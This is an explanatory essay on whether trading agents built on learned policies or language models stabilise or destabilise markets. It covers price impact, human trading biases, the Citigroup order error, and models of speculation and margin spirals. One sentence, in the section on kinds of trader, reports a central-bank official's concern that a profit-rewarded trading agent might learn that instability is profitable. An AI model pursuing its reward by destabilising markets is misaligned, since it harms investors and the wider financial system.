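# Do trading agents without human biases make markets safer or more fragile?

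## What is a learned trading agent, and what makes a market fragile?

Automated trading is the use of computer programs to buy and sell shares, bonds, currencies and other assets. For most of its history, people wrote the rules that these programs followed. A learned trading agent instead chooses its trades using a policy (a way of deciding what to do based on what it observes) that it acquired from data or experience. Language-model traders are learned agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, GPT and Gemini.

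People disagree about what such agents will do to markets. Programs don't tire or worry about losses, so a market full of them might be calmer than a market full of people. But thousands of programs built on the same few models could also all sell in the same minute and turn a small shock into a crash. To judge which is more likely, we first need to know how prices move.

### One sell order

Most stock exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a list of the prices at which traders are currently offering to buy (bids) and to sell (asks). Imagine a share whose lowest ask is $100.02 and whose bids look like this:

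| Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares left after a sale of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100.00 | 300 | 0 |
| $99.95 | 400 | 0 |
| $99.80 | 500 | 200 |
| $99.00 | 800 | 800 |
| $98.50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A fund sends an order to sell 1,000 shares immediately at the best prices available in the order book. The exchange fills it starting with the highest bid: 300 shares at $100.00, 400 at $99.95 and the last 300 at $99.80. The fund receives $99,920, an average of $99.92 a share, and the best bid has fallen from $100.00 to $99.80. That 20-cent drop is the order's price impact, the price change that the order causes. The price fell because the order was larger than the number of shares bid for at $100.00, not because of any news about the company.

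Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. Much of it comes from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the gap between the two prices (two cents here). Suppose one market maker had posted 900 of the 1,200 shares in the top three rows. If it keeps buying while the price falls, it will hold shares worth less than it paid, so it has good reason to cancel its bids when the price starts to fall. If it does, only 100 shares remain at each of the top three prices, and the same order for 1,000 shares pushes the price down to $99.00. The price impact is now a dollar, five times as large as before.

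Now suppose the book is full again and there is a second trader, a program with a stop-loss rule that sells 1,000 shares if the best bid drops to $99.80. The fund's sale triggers this rule. The program's order takes the 200 shares left at $99.80 and all 800 at $99.00, which leaves the best bid at $98.50. The fund's sale would have lowered the price by only 20 cents on its own, but with the program's sale the price falls by $1.50. If a third program has its stop at $98.50, the fall continues. If another trader had instead seen the price at $99.80, decided that the share was still worth $100 and bid for 2,000 shares, the fall would have stopped there.

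### Absorbing a shock or amplifying it

In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as a member of the Bank of England committee that monitors financial stability, Hall (2024) distinguished stable systems, which absorb outside shocks, from unstable ones, which amplify them. A fragile market amplifies shocks such as a large sale, a false headline or real news.

A big price move is not proof of fragility. If a company loses half of the income that investors expected from it, a price that halves has done its job. What counts is the movement beyond anything that the change in fundamental value (what the asset is worth, given the income it should pay) can justify. Four measures of market quality come up again and again in the research:

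- the average distance between the price and fundamental value, which is easy to compute in a laboratory market, where the experimenter sets the dividends, and very hard to compute in a real one;
- volatility, meaning how much the price jumps about, usually the standard deviation of its changes;
- the size of the worst losses, for instance the deepest fall from a peak;
- liquidity under stress, for instance how many shares buyers still want near the last price while that price is falling.

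These can conflict. For example, two hypothetical markets each trade a share worth exactly $100 for a year of 250 days. In market A, the closing price alternates between $1 too high and $1 too low. In market B, it alternates between 20 cents too high and 20 cents too low, except on one day, when it falls to $88 before recovering the next day.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from fundamental value | $1.00 | $0.25 |
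| Volatility (standard deviation of daily changes) | $2.00 | $1.16 |
| Worst one-day fall | $2.00 | $12.20 |
| Shares that buyers want within $1 of the last price, on the worst day | 5,000 | 300 |

An investor who bought in market B at $100, with $90 of it borrowed, lost everything on the day of the collapse, even though market B looks much better than market A on the first two rows. The same investor in market A was never in danger. Liquidity under stress can be observed only when there is stress, so anyone who studied market B over a period that left out that day would have put its worst fall at 40 cents.

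Hall gives a reason to expect this combination in practice. Capital flows to whichever traders perform best. If programs price assets better than people do, the people lose their funding and leave, and prices track fundamental value more closely. But as more money chases the same strategy, each trade earns less, and traders borrow more to keep their returns up. When conditions change, the borrowers have to sell more, and fewer traders with a different view remain to buy from them. Hall's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which nearly collapsed after Russia's 1998 financial crisis before the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue. This is only one episode, and every trader in it was human, but it suggests that very clever trading can make a market efficient for years and then leave it fragile.

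### Four kinds of automated trader

The stop-loss program above is the simplest kind, one that follows fixed rules and learns nothing. A person decides when it trades, how much and at what price, and if it goes wrong, one can usually find the line of code responsible. Much high-speed trading has worked this way, including some of the trading in the 2010 Flash Crash.

Other programs make a statistical prediction and pass it to fixed rules. For example, a program might learn from past data how the balance between bids and asks predicts the next small price move. A person still chooses the inputs and what to predict, and writes the rule that turns a forecast into an order ("buy 200 shares if the forecast is above a set threshold, and never hold more than 5,000"). Hall cites a survey of proprietary trading firms by the Dutch regulator AFM, which found that machine learning was widely used by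 2024, but mostly as linear and logistic regression, both old and simple methods. Hall understood that firms also used deep learning, which trains large neural networks, to look for new trading signals that they built into more traditional programs. A language model that scores headlines for a hand-written trading rule also belongs in this group. None of these programs is a learned trading agent in the full sense, because a person wrote the step from forecast to trade.

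Reinforcement learning removes that step. The program tries an action, observes the reward (typically profit), and shifts towards actions that brought high rewards in similar situations. Goldstein's *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper on simulated markets, describes two settings that govern this process. The first is how much weight a new experience gets against everything learned before. The second is how often the program tries something new instead of repeating its best known action, which usually declines during training. The person chooses these settings, the reward, the permitted actions and the training market, but not the strategy. According to Goldstein, the resulting strategies may be ones that the people deploying the program would never have thought of. A reward based on profit alone does not discourage trades that destabilise the market, and Hall worries that the program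 might even learn that instability is profitable.

A language-model trader is built on a model that, before it is used to trade, has learned from an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, including people writing about markets. The operator then supplies prices, news, the current holdings and written instructions, and the model outputs a decision to buy, sell or hold. *Agentic Trading*, a survey of the field by Xia, You and colleagues (2026), describes a loop in which the agent takes in market information, stores experiences, reasons about what to do, places the trade and adapts to the result. Some designs split the job among several copies of a model that act as analyst, researcher, manager and trader. The operator chooses the model, the data feeds, the limits on what the agent may do with the money, and the instructions, which can be as brief as "trade technology stocks sensibly."

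These categories overlap, since a developer can also train a language model by reinforcement learning on trading profits. Research on these agents is uneven. Of the 185 studies Xia and colleagues gathered, 80 tested a system that outputs trades, and only 47 of those reported explicit transaction costs. These costs can easily wipe out the profits of an agent that trades often, so published returns deserve some suspicion.

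### How many are trading now

As far as anyone can tell, large firms use few learned trading agents. The best evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth AI survey that the Bank of England has run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the country's markets regulator. The share of firms using some form of AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that the share had reached 86% by 2026, but that use in autonomous trading remained limited.

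"AI of some sort" could be a fraud filter, so the narrower figures are more useful. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reported that 80% of surveyed firms had deployed AI agents for some purpose, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one firm in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. The survey percentages are rough because they rest on self-reported answers from about 100 firms, all regulated by British authorities. Goldstein notes that researchers have no data on which market participants use which algorithms, so nobody outside the firms can say what share of trading volume comes from learned agents.

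The survey also found that outside companies provide the AI in 53% of the systems that firms consider most important. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports the same figure. Three providers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms listed, and only 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth. Two banks that rent the same model are exposed to the same faulty update, even if they use the model to make different trades.

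Retail investors have moved faster. On May 27, 2026, the American broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account, which holds only the money the customer puts into it. The customer can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies can be hard to monitor or stop in real time, and says it does not supervise or audit the agents. The Information put the number of accounts at more than 70,000 by early July, compared with 27.7 million Robinhood customers. On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers had opened an agent account and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses per account per day, but it includes price lookups, so it doesn't measure trading. The company also announced agents built into its own app, which need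 the customer's approval for each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. Webull, Public.com and eToro offer related services, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*.

Robinhood's agent accounts were still small in October, when customers held just over $250 million in them, out of nearly $400 billion on the whole platform, according to the earnings-call transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is about 0.06% of the platform's assets, and roughly $1,700 per account if there are 150,000 accounts, the figure cited in Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). Sums this small could hardly move the price of a giant company. Wang and Saxena are more concerned about thinly traded shares, which have so few buy orders waiting that a modest burst of selling can push the price down a long way.

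### Three claims

Arguments about whether these agents will calm markets or break them tend to run together three separate claims:

1. Learned trading agents are free of the biases that human traders have.
2. Traders without biases make a stable market.
3. Agents that resemble one another make a fragile market.

The expectation that markets will be calmer because machines don't panic depends on both of the first two claims, that the agents are unbiased and that unbiased traders make a stable market. The first is about programs, and experiments can test it. There is reason to doubt it for language-model traders, because they learned from text written by the people whose biases they are supposed to lack. The second is about economics, and it could be false even if every agent were level-headed. The stop-loss program in the order book had no emotions, but it pushed the price down by another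 $1.30 by following its owner's instructions.

Regulators worry about resemblance among trading agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered the same danger of many agents responding to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). Hall returned to the subject that month too, adding collusion and a loss of liquidity to the list of dangers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). These are warnings about what could happen, but Wang and Saxena give a concrete reason to take them seriously: builders of trading agents copy a few published designs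 that share models and news feeds.

The effect of having similar agents also depends on how they trade. A thousand identical agents that buy whenever a share drops below its fundamental value would have stopped the fall in the order book at once, while a thousand with stop-losses would have emptied the book. Hall suspects that markets owe some of their resilience to the limits of human reasoning, because people who each understand only part of the situation make different mistakes and so trade differently. If he is right, removing human biases could make traders more alike and markets less resilient. He holds this as an intuition about the medium term, and thinks it quite possible that new AI models will make markets more diverse before they make them less so.

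## What damage do human bias, emotion and fatigue do in trading?

Decades of research have found that human limits mostly cost people money, which runs against Hall's suspicion that those limits keep markets resilient. This research is the best argument for letting programs trade instead. Most of it measures individual traders' losses, and much less of it examines whether prices become less accurate. Prices can stay close to fundamental value even when many traders make expensive mistakes, as long as the mistakes cancel out or somebody else trades against them.

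### Selling winners and keeping losers

The best-documented mistake is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning positions too early and hold losing ones too long. Terrance Odean tested for it in 1998, using account records from January 1987 to December 1993. *The Courage of Misguided Convictions*, by Barber and Odean, describes the data set, which covers 10,000 accounts picked at random from the customers of a national discount brokerage.

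On each day that a customer sold something, Odean worked out what fraction of the available gains the customer had realised, and what fraction of the available losses. Someone who holds four shares that are up and five that are down, and who sells one of the four, has realised 25% of the gains and none of the losses. Odean compared fractions rather than numbers of sales because, after a few years of rising prices, most people hold more winners than losers and would sell more winners even if they chose at random.

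Over the whole sample, customers realised 14.8% of their gains and 9.8% of their losses, so they were about one and a half times as likely to sell a given winner as a given loser. American tax law rewards the opposite, because a realised loss lowers the tax bill and a realised gain raises it. December was the exception to the pattern, according to the digest of Odean's paper in the Association for Investment Management and Research's *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, so customers seem to have considered tax only at the end of the year. Later returns did not justify keeping the losers either, because over the following year the winners that customers had sold beat the losers they had kept by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

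Regret is the usual explanation for why investors hold on to losing investments, since selling one means admitting that buying it was a mistake. A program that doesn't use the purchase price as an input can't make this error.

### Tired analysts

The largest study of fatigue in finance looks at analysts, who forecast company earnings for investors, rather than at traders. In *Decision Fatigue and Heuristic Analyst Forecasts*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2018) collected 386,924 time-stamped forecasts of annual earnings per share from 2002 to 2015 and tested whether an analyst's later forecasts on a given day were worse than the earlier ones. Because some companies' earnings are harder to forecast than others', they scored each forecast against those of other analysts covering the same company.

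An analyst's third forecast of the day is an estimated 0.07 or so standard deviations less accurate than their first, which is a small effect. Comparisons between analysts and across days gave estimates two to three times as large, but those also reflect differences between people and between busy and quiet days.

As analysts tired, from the first forecast of the day to the second, the chance that they reissued an old forecast rose by 6.4 percentage points. The chance that a new forecast moved from the analyst's previous figure towards the consensus rose by 2.3 points. Rounding to the nearest five cents barely changed. So tiredness made analysts a little more like one another, which counts somewhat against the idea that human weakness is a source of variety. Investors appear to have noticed, since share prices reacted less to revisions that came late in an analyst's sequence of forecasts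 for the day.

There are three reasons for caution. The same-day comparison rests on about a third of the forecasts, because the rest came on days when the analyst issued only one. Analysts also choose the order of their work, so if they start with the companies they know most about, their later forecasts will be worse even if they aren't tired. Hirshleifer and colleagues got similar results after dropping all forecasts that followed an earnings announcement, but they concede that they can't rule this explanation out. Finally, psychologists disagree about whether decision fatigue exists, after a large experiment across many laboratories failed to find the underlying effect.

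### Hormones and heart rates

Emotion is harder to observe than a sale or a forecast, and researchers have mostly studied it through physiological measurements. In the best-known study, *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor* (2008), Coates and Herbert followed 17 male traders in the City of London for eight consecutive working days. They took saliva samples at 11 a.m. and 4 p.m., before and after the bulk of the day's trading, and the traders recorded their profit or loss each time.

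Traders made more money on days when their morning testosterone was high. Their cortisol, a hormone that rises under stress, went up with the variance of their results and with market volatility. *Understanding Risky Behavior*, a review of this research, reports that average cortisol rose 68% as volatility increased over about a week.

The researchers used this to build a theory of booms and crashes, described in the University of Cambridge's *Research provides insight into irrational decision making during crashes and bubbles*. In their theory, winning during a boom raises traders' testosterone, which increases their appetite for risk and leads them to bid prices up further. In a crash, weeks of high cortisol make traders avoid risk just when the market needs buyers. If the theory is right, traders' hormonal responses amplify shocks, and replacing traders with programs would remove that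 source of amplification.

Seventeen men are a small sample for such a big theory. The study observed neither a boom nor a crash, and the market was unusually calm at the time, according to National Geographic's *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits*. All the traders also lived through the same eight days, so the link between cortisol and market volatility rests on only eight days of volatility, however many saliva samples the researchers took. Taken at face value, the testosterone result favours hormones, because traders with higher morning testosterone did better.

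For *Cortisol and testosterone increase financial risk taking and may destabilize markets*, Cueva, Roberts and colleagues (2015) had 142 people trade an asset with a fundamental value of £1 in laboratory markets, typically ten to a market. In the all-male and mixed markets, the group's average cortisol before trading accounted for about a third of the variation in how far trades strayed from that value. The all-female markets showed no such link. This was only a correlation, so the researchers then gave hormones to young men and had them invest in two simulated shares whose prices switched between calm and volatile phases. After a dose of cortisol, 34 men put on average 70% more into the volatile shares than they did after a placebo. After testosterone, 41 men put in 46% more. Both results were statistically significant, but not by much.

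Cortisol therefore made people bolder, while the theory of crashes depends on it making them timid. The length of exposure could explain the difference. Coates, Gurnell and Sarnyai, in *From molecule to market*, argue that a brief rise in these hormones may sharpen performance while a long one may lead to irrational choices, and the men in the experiment had taken a single dose an hour earlier. If so, the fearful half of the loop applies to slumps that last for weeks, and removing hormones from the market would do little about a five-minute crash. The testosterone half is also open to question, because *Novelty, Stress, and Biological Roots in Human Market Behavior* describes a trial in which neither testosterone nor oestrogen detectably changed the behaviour of 200 women.

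Emotion may also be part of a trader's skill. In a 2002 study, Andrew Lo and Dmitry Repin recorded signals such as skin conductance and pulse from 10 professional traders as they worked, alongside live prices. Even the very experienced traders responded physically to sudden market events and periods of high volatility. Lo and Repin concluded that emotional responses play a real part in how professionals process risk. If emotion only interfered with trading, one might expect people who have traded for decades to have lost these responses.

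That inference is weaker than it sounds, because a racing pulse in a good trader may be doing nothing useful. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time extended psychophysiological analysis of financial risk processing*, repeated the exercise with Lo on a larger scale, using wristbands on 55 traders at one global financial institution. The more experienced traders were calmer, as measured by how far their bodily signals departed from their own baseline. On average, activation peaked 15 to 25 minutes after a trade, which is too late to have helped with that decision. Singh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the traders who reacted most intensely to gains and losses had significantly worse results. So the evidence fits moderate emotion being harmless or mildly useful and strong emotion being expensive, but the samples are too small to support much more than that:

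| Study | People | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Lo and Repin | 10 traders | 49 to 83 minutes each |
| Coates and Herbert | 17 male traders | 8 working days |
| Singh and colleagues | 55 traders at one institution | 5 working days each |
| Cueva and colleagues, laboratory markets | 142 volunteers | 15 two-minute trading periods |
| Cueva and colleagues, hormone doses | 34 and 41 young men | 2 sessions each, one on placebo |

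### Do the mistakes reach prices?

The findings so far are about people who hurt, or might hurt, themselves. For market stability, it matters whether they also move prices, and the most direct evidence comes from the Chicago Board of Trade. Coval and Shumway (2005), in *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?*, studied professionals there who traded Treasury bond futures (contracts to buy or sell US government bonds at a later date) for their own account. The traders hated to finish the day down, so after a losing morning they regularly took more risk than usual in the afternoon to win the money back.

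Traders in a hurry to recover a loss moved prices by buying above the last price or selling below it. But in a 2001 draft, Coval and Shumway reported that prices reverted strongly within the next ten minutes. On afternoons when many traders had lost money in the morning, prices were more volatile over short intervals but not over the afternoon as a whole.

According to the CFA Institute digest (2005), the reversal happened because other traders treated the losers as noise traders, whose orders carry no information about fundamental value, and traded aggressively against them. Professional traders did have the bias, but the market mostly absorbed its effects. The digest also reports Coval and Shumway's caution that their data covered too short a period to settle the volatility question.

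The correction depended on other people in the trading pit who had not lost money that morning, or who at least were not chasing their losses in the same direction. There are plenty of them on an ordinary day, but there may not be when nearly everyone is losing on the same position.

The disposition effect may even work against a crash. An investor who can't bear to sell at a loss holds on as the price falls, whereas a stop-loss program sells. Holding on costs the investor money, and prices may take longer to reflect bad news, but there are fewer sell orders in a panic when many investors refuse to sell. Biases can also offset each other. Some theories predict that the disposition effect creates momentum, because prices catch up slowly with news. A study of Taiwanese investors summarised by CXO Advisory found the effect but no momentum from it, perhaps because other investors were chasing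 recent winners, which pushed prices the opposite way.

### People and programs side by side

If human psychology causes the disposition effect, programs trading the same shares should not show it. Liaudinskas (2022) tested this in *Human vs. machine*, using trade records from the Copenhagen stock exchange to compare human day traders with algorithms that traded in a similar way. The humans showed a substantial disposition effect, while the algorithms' effect was, on average, indistinguishable from zero.

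Strategy can also make traders sell winners faster than losers, for example if they buy after falls and sell after rises because they expect prices to return to normal. In another version of the study, *Rationality and Disposition Effect in Algorithmic Trading*, Liaudinskas found that 17% of the algorithms realised gains faster than losses, but their contrarian strategy explained this and they made money. He used the weather to separate psychology from strategy. The human traders' disposition effect grew on colder days and the algorithms' did not. Cold weather in Copenhagen should not change a trader's view of whether a share will rebound, so the difference points to mood. According to an earlier abstract of *Human vs. Machine*, the disposition effect also hurt the human traders' performance.

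This is good evidence that automation can remove a bias from trading, but weaker evidence about learned trading agents. The trades predate language-model traders. Also, a programmer who writes a selling rule can leave regret out of it, but nobody writes the selling rule for a language-model trader.

Most people would not hand over their trading completely, so for them the closer comparison is taking advice. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied investors who adopted a robo-adviser, a program that proposes a portfolio suited to the customer's holdings and preferences. Investors who had held only a few stocks came to own more of them, with less volatility and better returns, while those who were already well diversified gained little. An earlier draft of the paper found that some investors traded more after adopting the program but did no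 better on average.

Three biases weakened among all adopters but did not disappear: the disposition effect, trend chasing (buying what has recently gone up, a form of extrapolation), and the rank effect (trading the best and worst performers in a portfolio and neglecting the middle). This comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Copenhagen one. Li An, a finance researcher who discussed the paper at a conference, described its main results in *Discussion on “The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising”* (2018) as a before-and-after comparison among adopters, and listed identification, meaning whether the program caused the change, among her concerns. People who sign up for a robo-adviser may have just decided to take their investments more seriously, and that decision could explain some of the improvement.

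### The Citigroup error of May 2022

Human error can also affect a whole market at once. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to The Trade's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, the trader typed the value of the 349-stock basket into the field for the number of units. The system created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended size.

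The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes Citigroup's hard blocks, which stop an order and can't be overridden by the trader, and its soft blocks, which produce a warning that the trader can dismiss. The basket set off 711 alerts, all but 65 of them soft, and the system listed them in one pop-up window with only the first 18 lines visible. The trader dismissed it without having to scroll through the rest. No hard block applied to the total value of a basket, although the equivalent desk in New York had one.

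The FCA (2024) found that existing controls stopped $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which began to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. It sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges, less than 1% of what it had received, before the trader cancelled the order. Several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes. Banking Dive reported that Stockholm's main index fell nearly 8% in five minutes. The two regulators fined the firm a combined £61.6 million.

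The mistake was human, and a program that assembled the basket from a checked instruction would probably not have made it. But the mistake moved the market because the next system in the chain was an algorithm that executed the order as given. A human broker who received an order to sell $189 billion of European shares in an afternoon would have called to check it.

Human monitoring failed too. One group's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. Another team was away on scheduled leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about oversized orders. The trader who had made the mistake was the first to notice it, about 15 minutes after entering the basket.

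## Would traders without bias give a stable market?

A market full of traders without human biases would not necessarily be stable. The algorithms in Copenhagen traded without a disposition effect, and learned trading agents may one day trade without any human bias. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether unbiased trading makes markets stable, mostly using models in which some traders reason as well as any program could.

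### Friedman's argument

Milton Friedman gave the classic argument that good traders make stable prices. He published it in 1953, in an essay on why governments should let exchange rates float. People who call speculation destabilising, he wrote, seldom realise that this is largely the same as saying that speculators lose money. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Speculators push prices away from their normal level only if, on average, they buy when prices are high and sell when they are low.
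2. Anyone who buys high and sells low loses money.
3. Traders who keep losing money run out of capital and leave.
4. The traders who remain buy low and sell high, which raises low prices and lowers high ones.

On this view, bias is a problem that competition is already solving, and unbiased programs would only speed up the work.

Friedman was more careful than this summary suggests. In the same passage, he allowed that professionals might make money while "a changing body of amateurs regularly lost larger sums", but he presumed that this was not the usual case. According to Tavlas (2023), in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969*, the essay began as a 1950 memorandum for an American government agency and offered no empirical evidence for its arguments.

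The third step, that losers disappear, is less certain than it looks. *The Economic Consequences of Noise Traders* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1987) models a market with two assets that pay the same fixed dividend. One has a fixed price because anyone can create more of it. The other is in limited supply, and noise traders misjudge its future price by a random amount that changes from period to period. Its price therefore fluctuates even though its dividends are certain. A sophisticated investor who buys it when noise traders are pessimistic may have to sell when they are even more pessimistic, so she buys less than she otherwise would.

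That leaves more of the risky asset to the noise traders. If they are optimistic on average, they hold a lot of it and collect the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk, including the risk that the noise traders themselves create. They can therefore earn more than the sophisticated investors. *Feedback and the Success of Irrational Investors* describes another way for them to survive. If share prices affect companies' cash flows, irrational buying can partly justify the higher prices it causes, and irrational investors can in some situations earn more than rational ones who have better information.

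So we can't assume that biased humans will go broke and leave the market once better traders arrive. Unbiased programs would probably have to trade alongside them for a long time, and that changes which strategies make the programs money.

### Buying ahead of the trend-followers

Friedman's first step has a bigger gap. Traders make money by buying before a price rises, and a price that is already too high can still rise. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues model this in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1989; journal version 1990). Some traders in the model extrapolate by rule, buying after prices rise and selling after they fall. A rational speculator who learns of good news does best to buy before these trend-followers do, and this early buying raises the price, which prompts the trend-followers to buy.

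Arnold and Brunner (2012) solve a version of this model in *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* that is simple enough to illustrate with numbers. Suppose a share is worth $100, and news raises its expected value to $110. Speculators learn the news on day 1 and everyone else on day 2. On day 2, the trend-followers buy one share for every dollar the price rose on day 1. The other investors, including the speculators, together sell two shares for every dollar the price is above $110. They don't sell more because the final payout is still uncertain, which makes betting against the share risky.

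Without speculators, nobody acts on the news on day 1. The price stays at $100, so the trend-followers have no reason to buy, and on day 2 the price rises to its correct level of $110. With speculators, the price jumps to $120 on day 1 and stays there. The trend-followers see a rise of $20 and want 20 shares, and the other traders are willing to sell them 20 shares at $120 because that is $10 above the correct price. The day 1 price can't settle at $110, because speculators who know the price will be higher tomorrow will keep buying today. In this version of the model, the number of speculators doesn't affect the price, as long as there are some.

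The speculators made no mistake, but they moved the price twice as far as the news justified. Friedman's test would not detect them, because they didn't lose money.

A small change to the timing reverses the result. Arnold and Brunner add a third trading day, with no news on it, and let the trend-followers react only to the previous day's price change. The speculators can now sell to the trend-followers on day 2 and buy the shares back at the same price on day 3. This trade has no risk, so they need no extra compensation to make it. The price goes to $110 on day 1 and stays there. Without speculators, the price overshoots, reaching $115 on day 3. Whether speculators calm this market or inflate it depends on how long the trend-followers keep buying, compared with how long the speculators must wait for the uncertainty to end.

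Hall draws a related distinction between two kinds of trading program. A value trader looks for assets whose price differs from what they are worth. A flow-analysis trader predicts what other traders will have to buy or sell, and will sell an asset that is already cheap if it expects more selling. Hall points out that most human traders already spend much of their effort modelling other participants. A program that learns from its profits has no reason to prefer value trading to flow analysis unless value trading earns more.

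Removing trend-followers and other irrational traders would not guarantee a stable market. In *Price Destabilizing Speculation*, Hart and Kreps (1986) constructed a market where speculation makes prices less stable even though everyone is rational and has the same information. The market is for a commodity such as wheat, with 100 fresh units arriving each period. The price is normally $10, but in one period out of a hundred, strong demand pushes it to $1,000. A warning sign appears before every such period, but nine out of ten warnings are false alarms.

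When speculators see the sign, they buy 50 units at $10 and store them, and 30 survive storage. This is a good bet, because one time in ten they sell at $1,000. But when the sign turns out to be false and no new one has appeared, they sell the 30 units on top of the usual 100, and the price drops to $9, lower than it ever went without them. This happens in about 8% of periods, so an observer would mostly see speculators buying, losing money and depressing the price, even though they were right to buy each time.

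Hart and Kreps admit that they contrived the example, and claim only that speculation can destabilise prices. They think rumours of war or famine may work in much the same way. Consumers in their example gain from the occasional low price. Stein (1987) regards this as a serious flaw in the whole line of research, because a less stable price need not leave people worse off. This objection matters less for a crash, in which the price swing can bankrupt traders and cut off their credit.

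In currency markets, which Friedman was writing about, the answer depends on the kind of shock. In *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation*, Ljungqvist (1993) found that speculators steady the exchange rate when a disturbance to the money supply is temporary, because they buy the weak currency and wait for it to recover. When the disturbance to money growth persists, they buy the strong currency and sell the weak one, which makes the rate more volatile. These models are all simple, and they don't show how often real markets resemble the bad cases. But they do undermine the general presumption that profitable trading stabilises markets.

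### Forced selling

Traders who borrow often can't choose when to sell, unlike the traders discussed so far. When a hedge fund buys a share with borrowed money, it must put up part of the price itself, called the margin, and its total margins can't exceed its capital. In *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009) showed how this constraint can turn a small loss into a large fall in price.

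In their numerical example, a share's fundamental value has just dropped from $130 to $120. Some investors want to sell 30 shares now, but the eventual buyers have not arrived yet. Speculators with $900 of capital can buy the shares and hold them until then. Lenders set the margin according to how much the price has been moving, and at a price of $120 it is about $30 a share. The speculators can therefore afford roughly 30 shares, so the price stays at $120.

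Now suppose the speculators lose $150 on some unrelated business. Their remaining $750 covers only about 25 shares, so the price has to fall. The lenders see a bigger price move and ask for more margin. Under the simplest form of their margin rule, the margin at a price of $100 would be about $44 a share, and $750 would cover only 17 shares. The speculators want to buy because they know the share is worth $120, but they can't fund the purchase. The price ends up well below fundamental value and stays there until the other buyers come. Even with the full $900, there is a second stable outcome at about $94, where the low price and high margins sustain each other.

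Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a margin spiral. A loss spiral can happen at the same time. Speculators who already own the share lose money as its price falls and have to sell some of it, which lowers the price again. The speculators in the model have no biases and know the correct value of the share throughout.

Lenders raise margins because they can't tell whether the share's price fell on bad news or only because buyers were missing. If they knew that the share was worth $120 and that its price would soon return there, they would feel safer lending against it at $100 and would lower margins. This supports the case for machine trading, since programs that value assets well could help lenders tell the two cases apart. In past crises, though, margins have tended to rise. In October 1987, the margin on a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose from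 $5,000 to as much as $15,000.

### The selling loop in numbers

One number captures how dangerous such a loop is. Suppose that each 1-point fall in the price triggers sales that lower it by a further *k* points. An initial shock of *S* points then leads to a second fall of *kS*, a third of *k*²*S*, and so on. If *k* is below 1, these add up to

total fall = *S* + *kS* + *k*²*S* + … = *S* / (1 − *k*).

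For a shock of 2 points, the falls look like this:

| *k* | First fall | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.02 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | no limit |

When *k* is 1, each round is as large as the one before, and the price keeps falling until something outside the loop stops it, such as a new buyer with cash or a halt in trading. The trend-followers' overshoot follows the same formula. They bought one share per dollar of price rise and the other traders sold two per dollar of overpricing, so *k* was 0.5 and news worth $10 moved the price by $20.

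The size of *k* is the amount that traders sell per point of price fall, multiplied by the price impact of those sales. Borrowing has a large effect on the amount sold. For example, suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, bought with $10 million of its own money and $90 million of borrowed money, and its lenders let it hold at most ten times its own money. If the shares fall by 1%, they are worth $99 million and the fund's own money falls to $9 million. It may now hold only $90 million of shares, so it must sell $9 million. If the fund had borrowed only $50 million and its limit were twice its own money, it would have to sell $1 million.

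Price impact depends on liquidity. Suppose the price starts at 100, so a point is 1%. If selling $9 million of shares lowers the price by half a point, *k* is 0.5 and the loop doubles a shock. If market makers have pulled back and the same sale lowers the price by 0.9 points, *k* is 0.9 and the loop multiplies the shock by ten.

Different traders' contributions to *k* add up. A second fund with the same shares and the same borrowing limit would raise *k* from 0.5 to 1, while an investor who buys as the price falls lowers it. Similar agents therefore either all raise *k* or all lower it, depending on how they trade.

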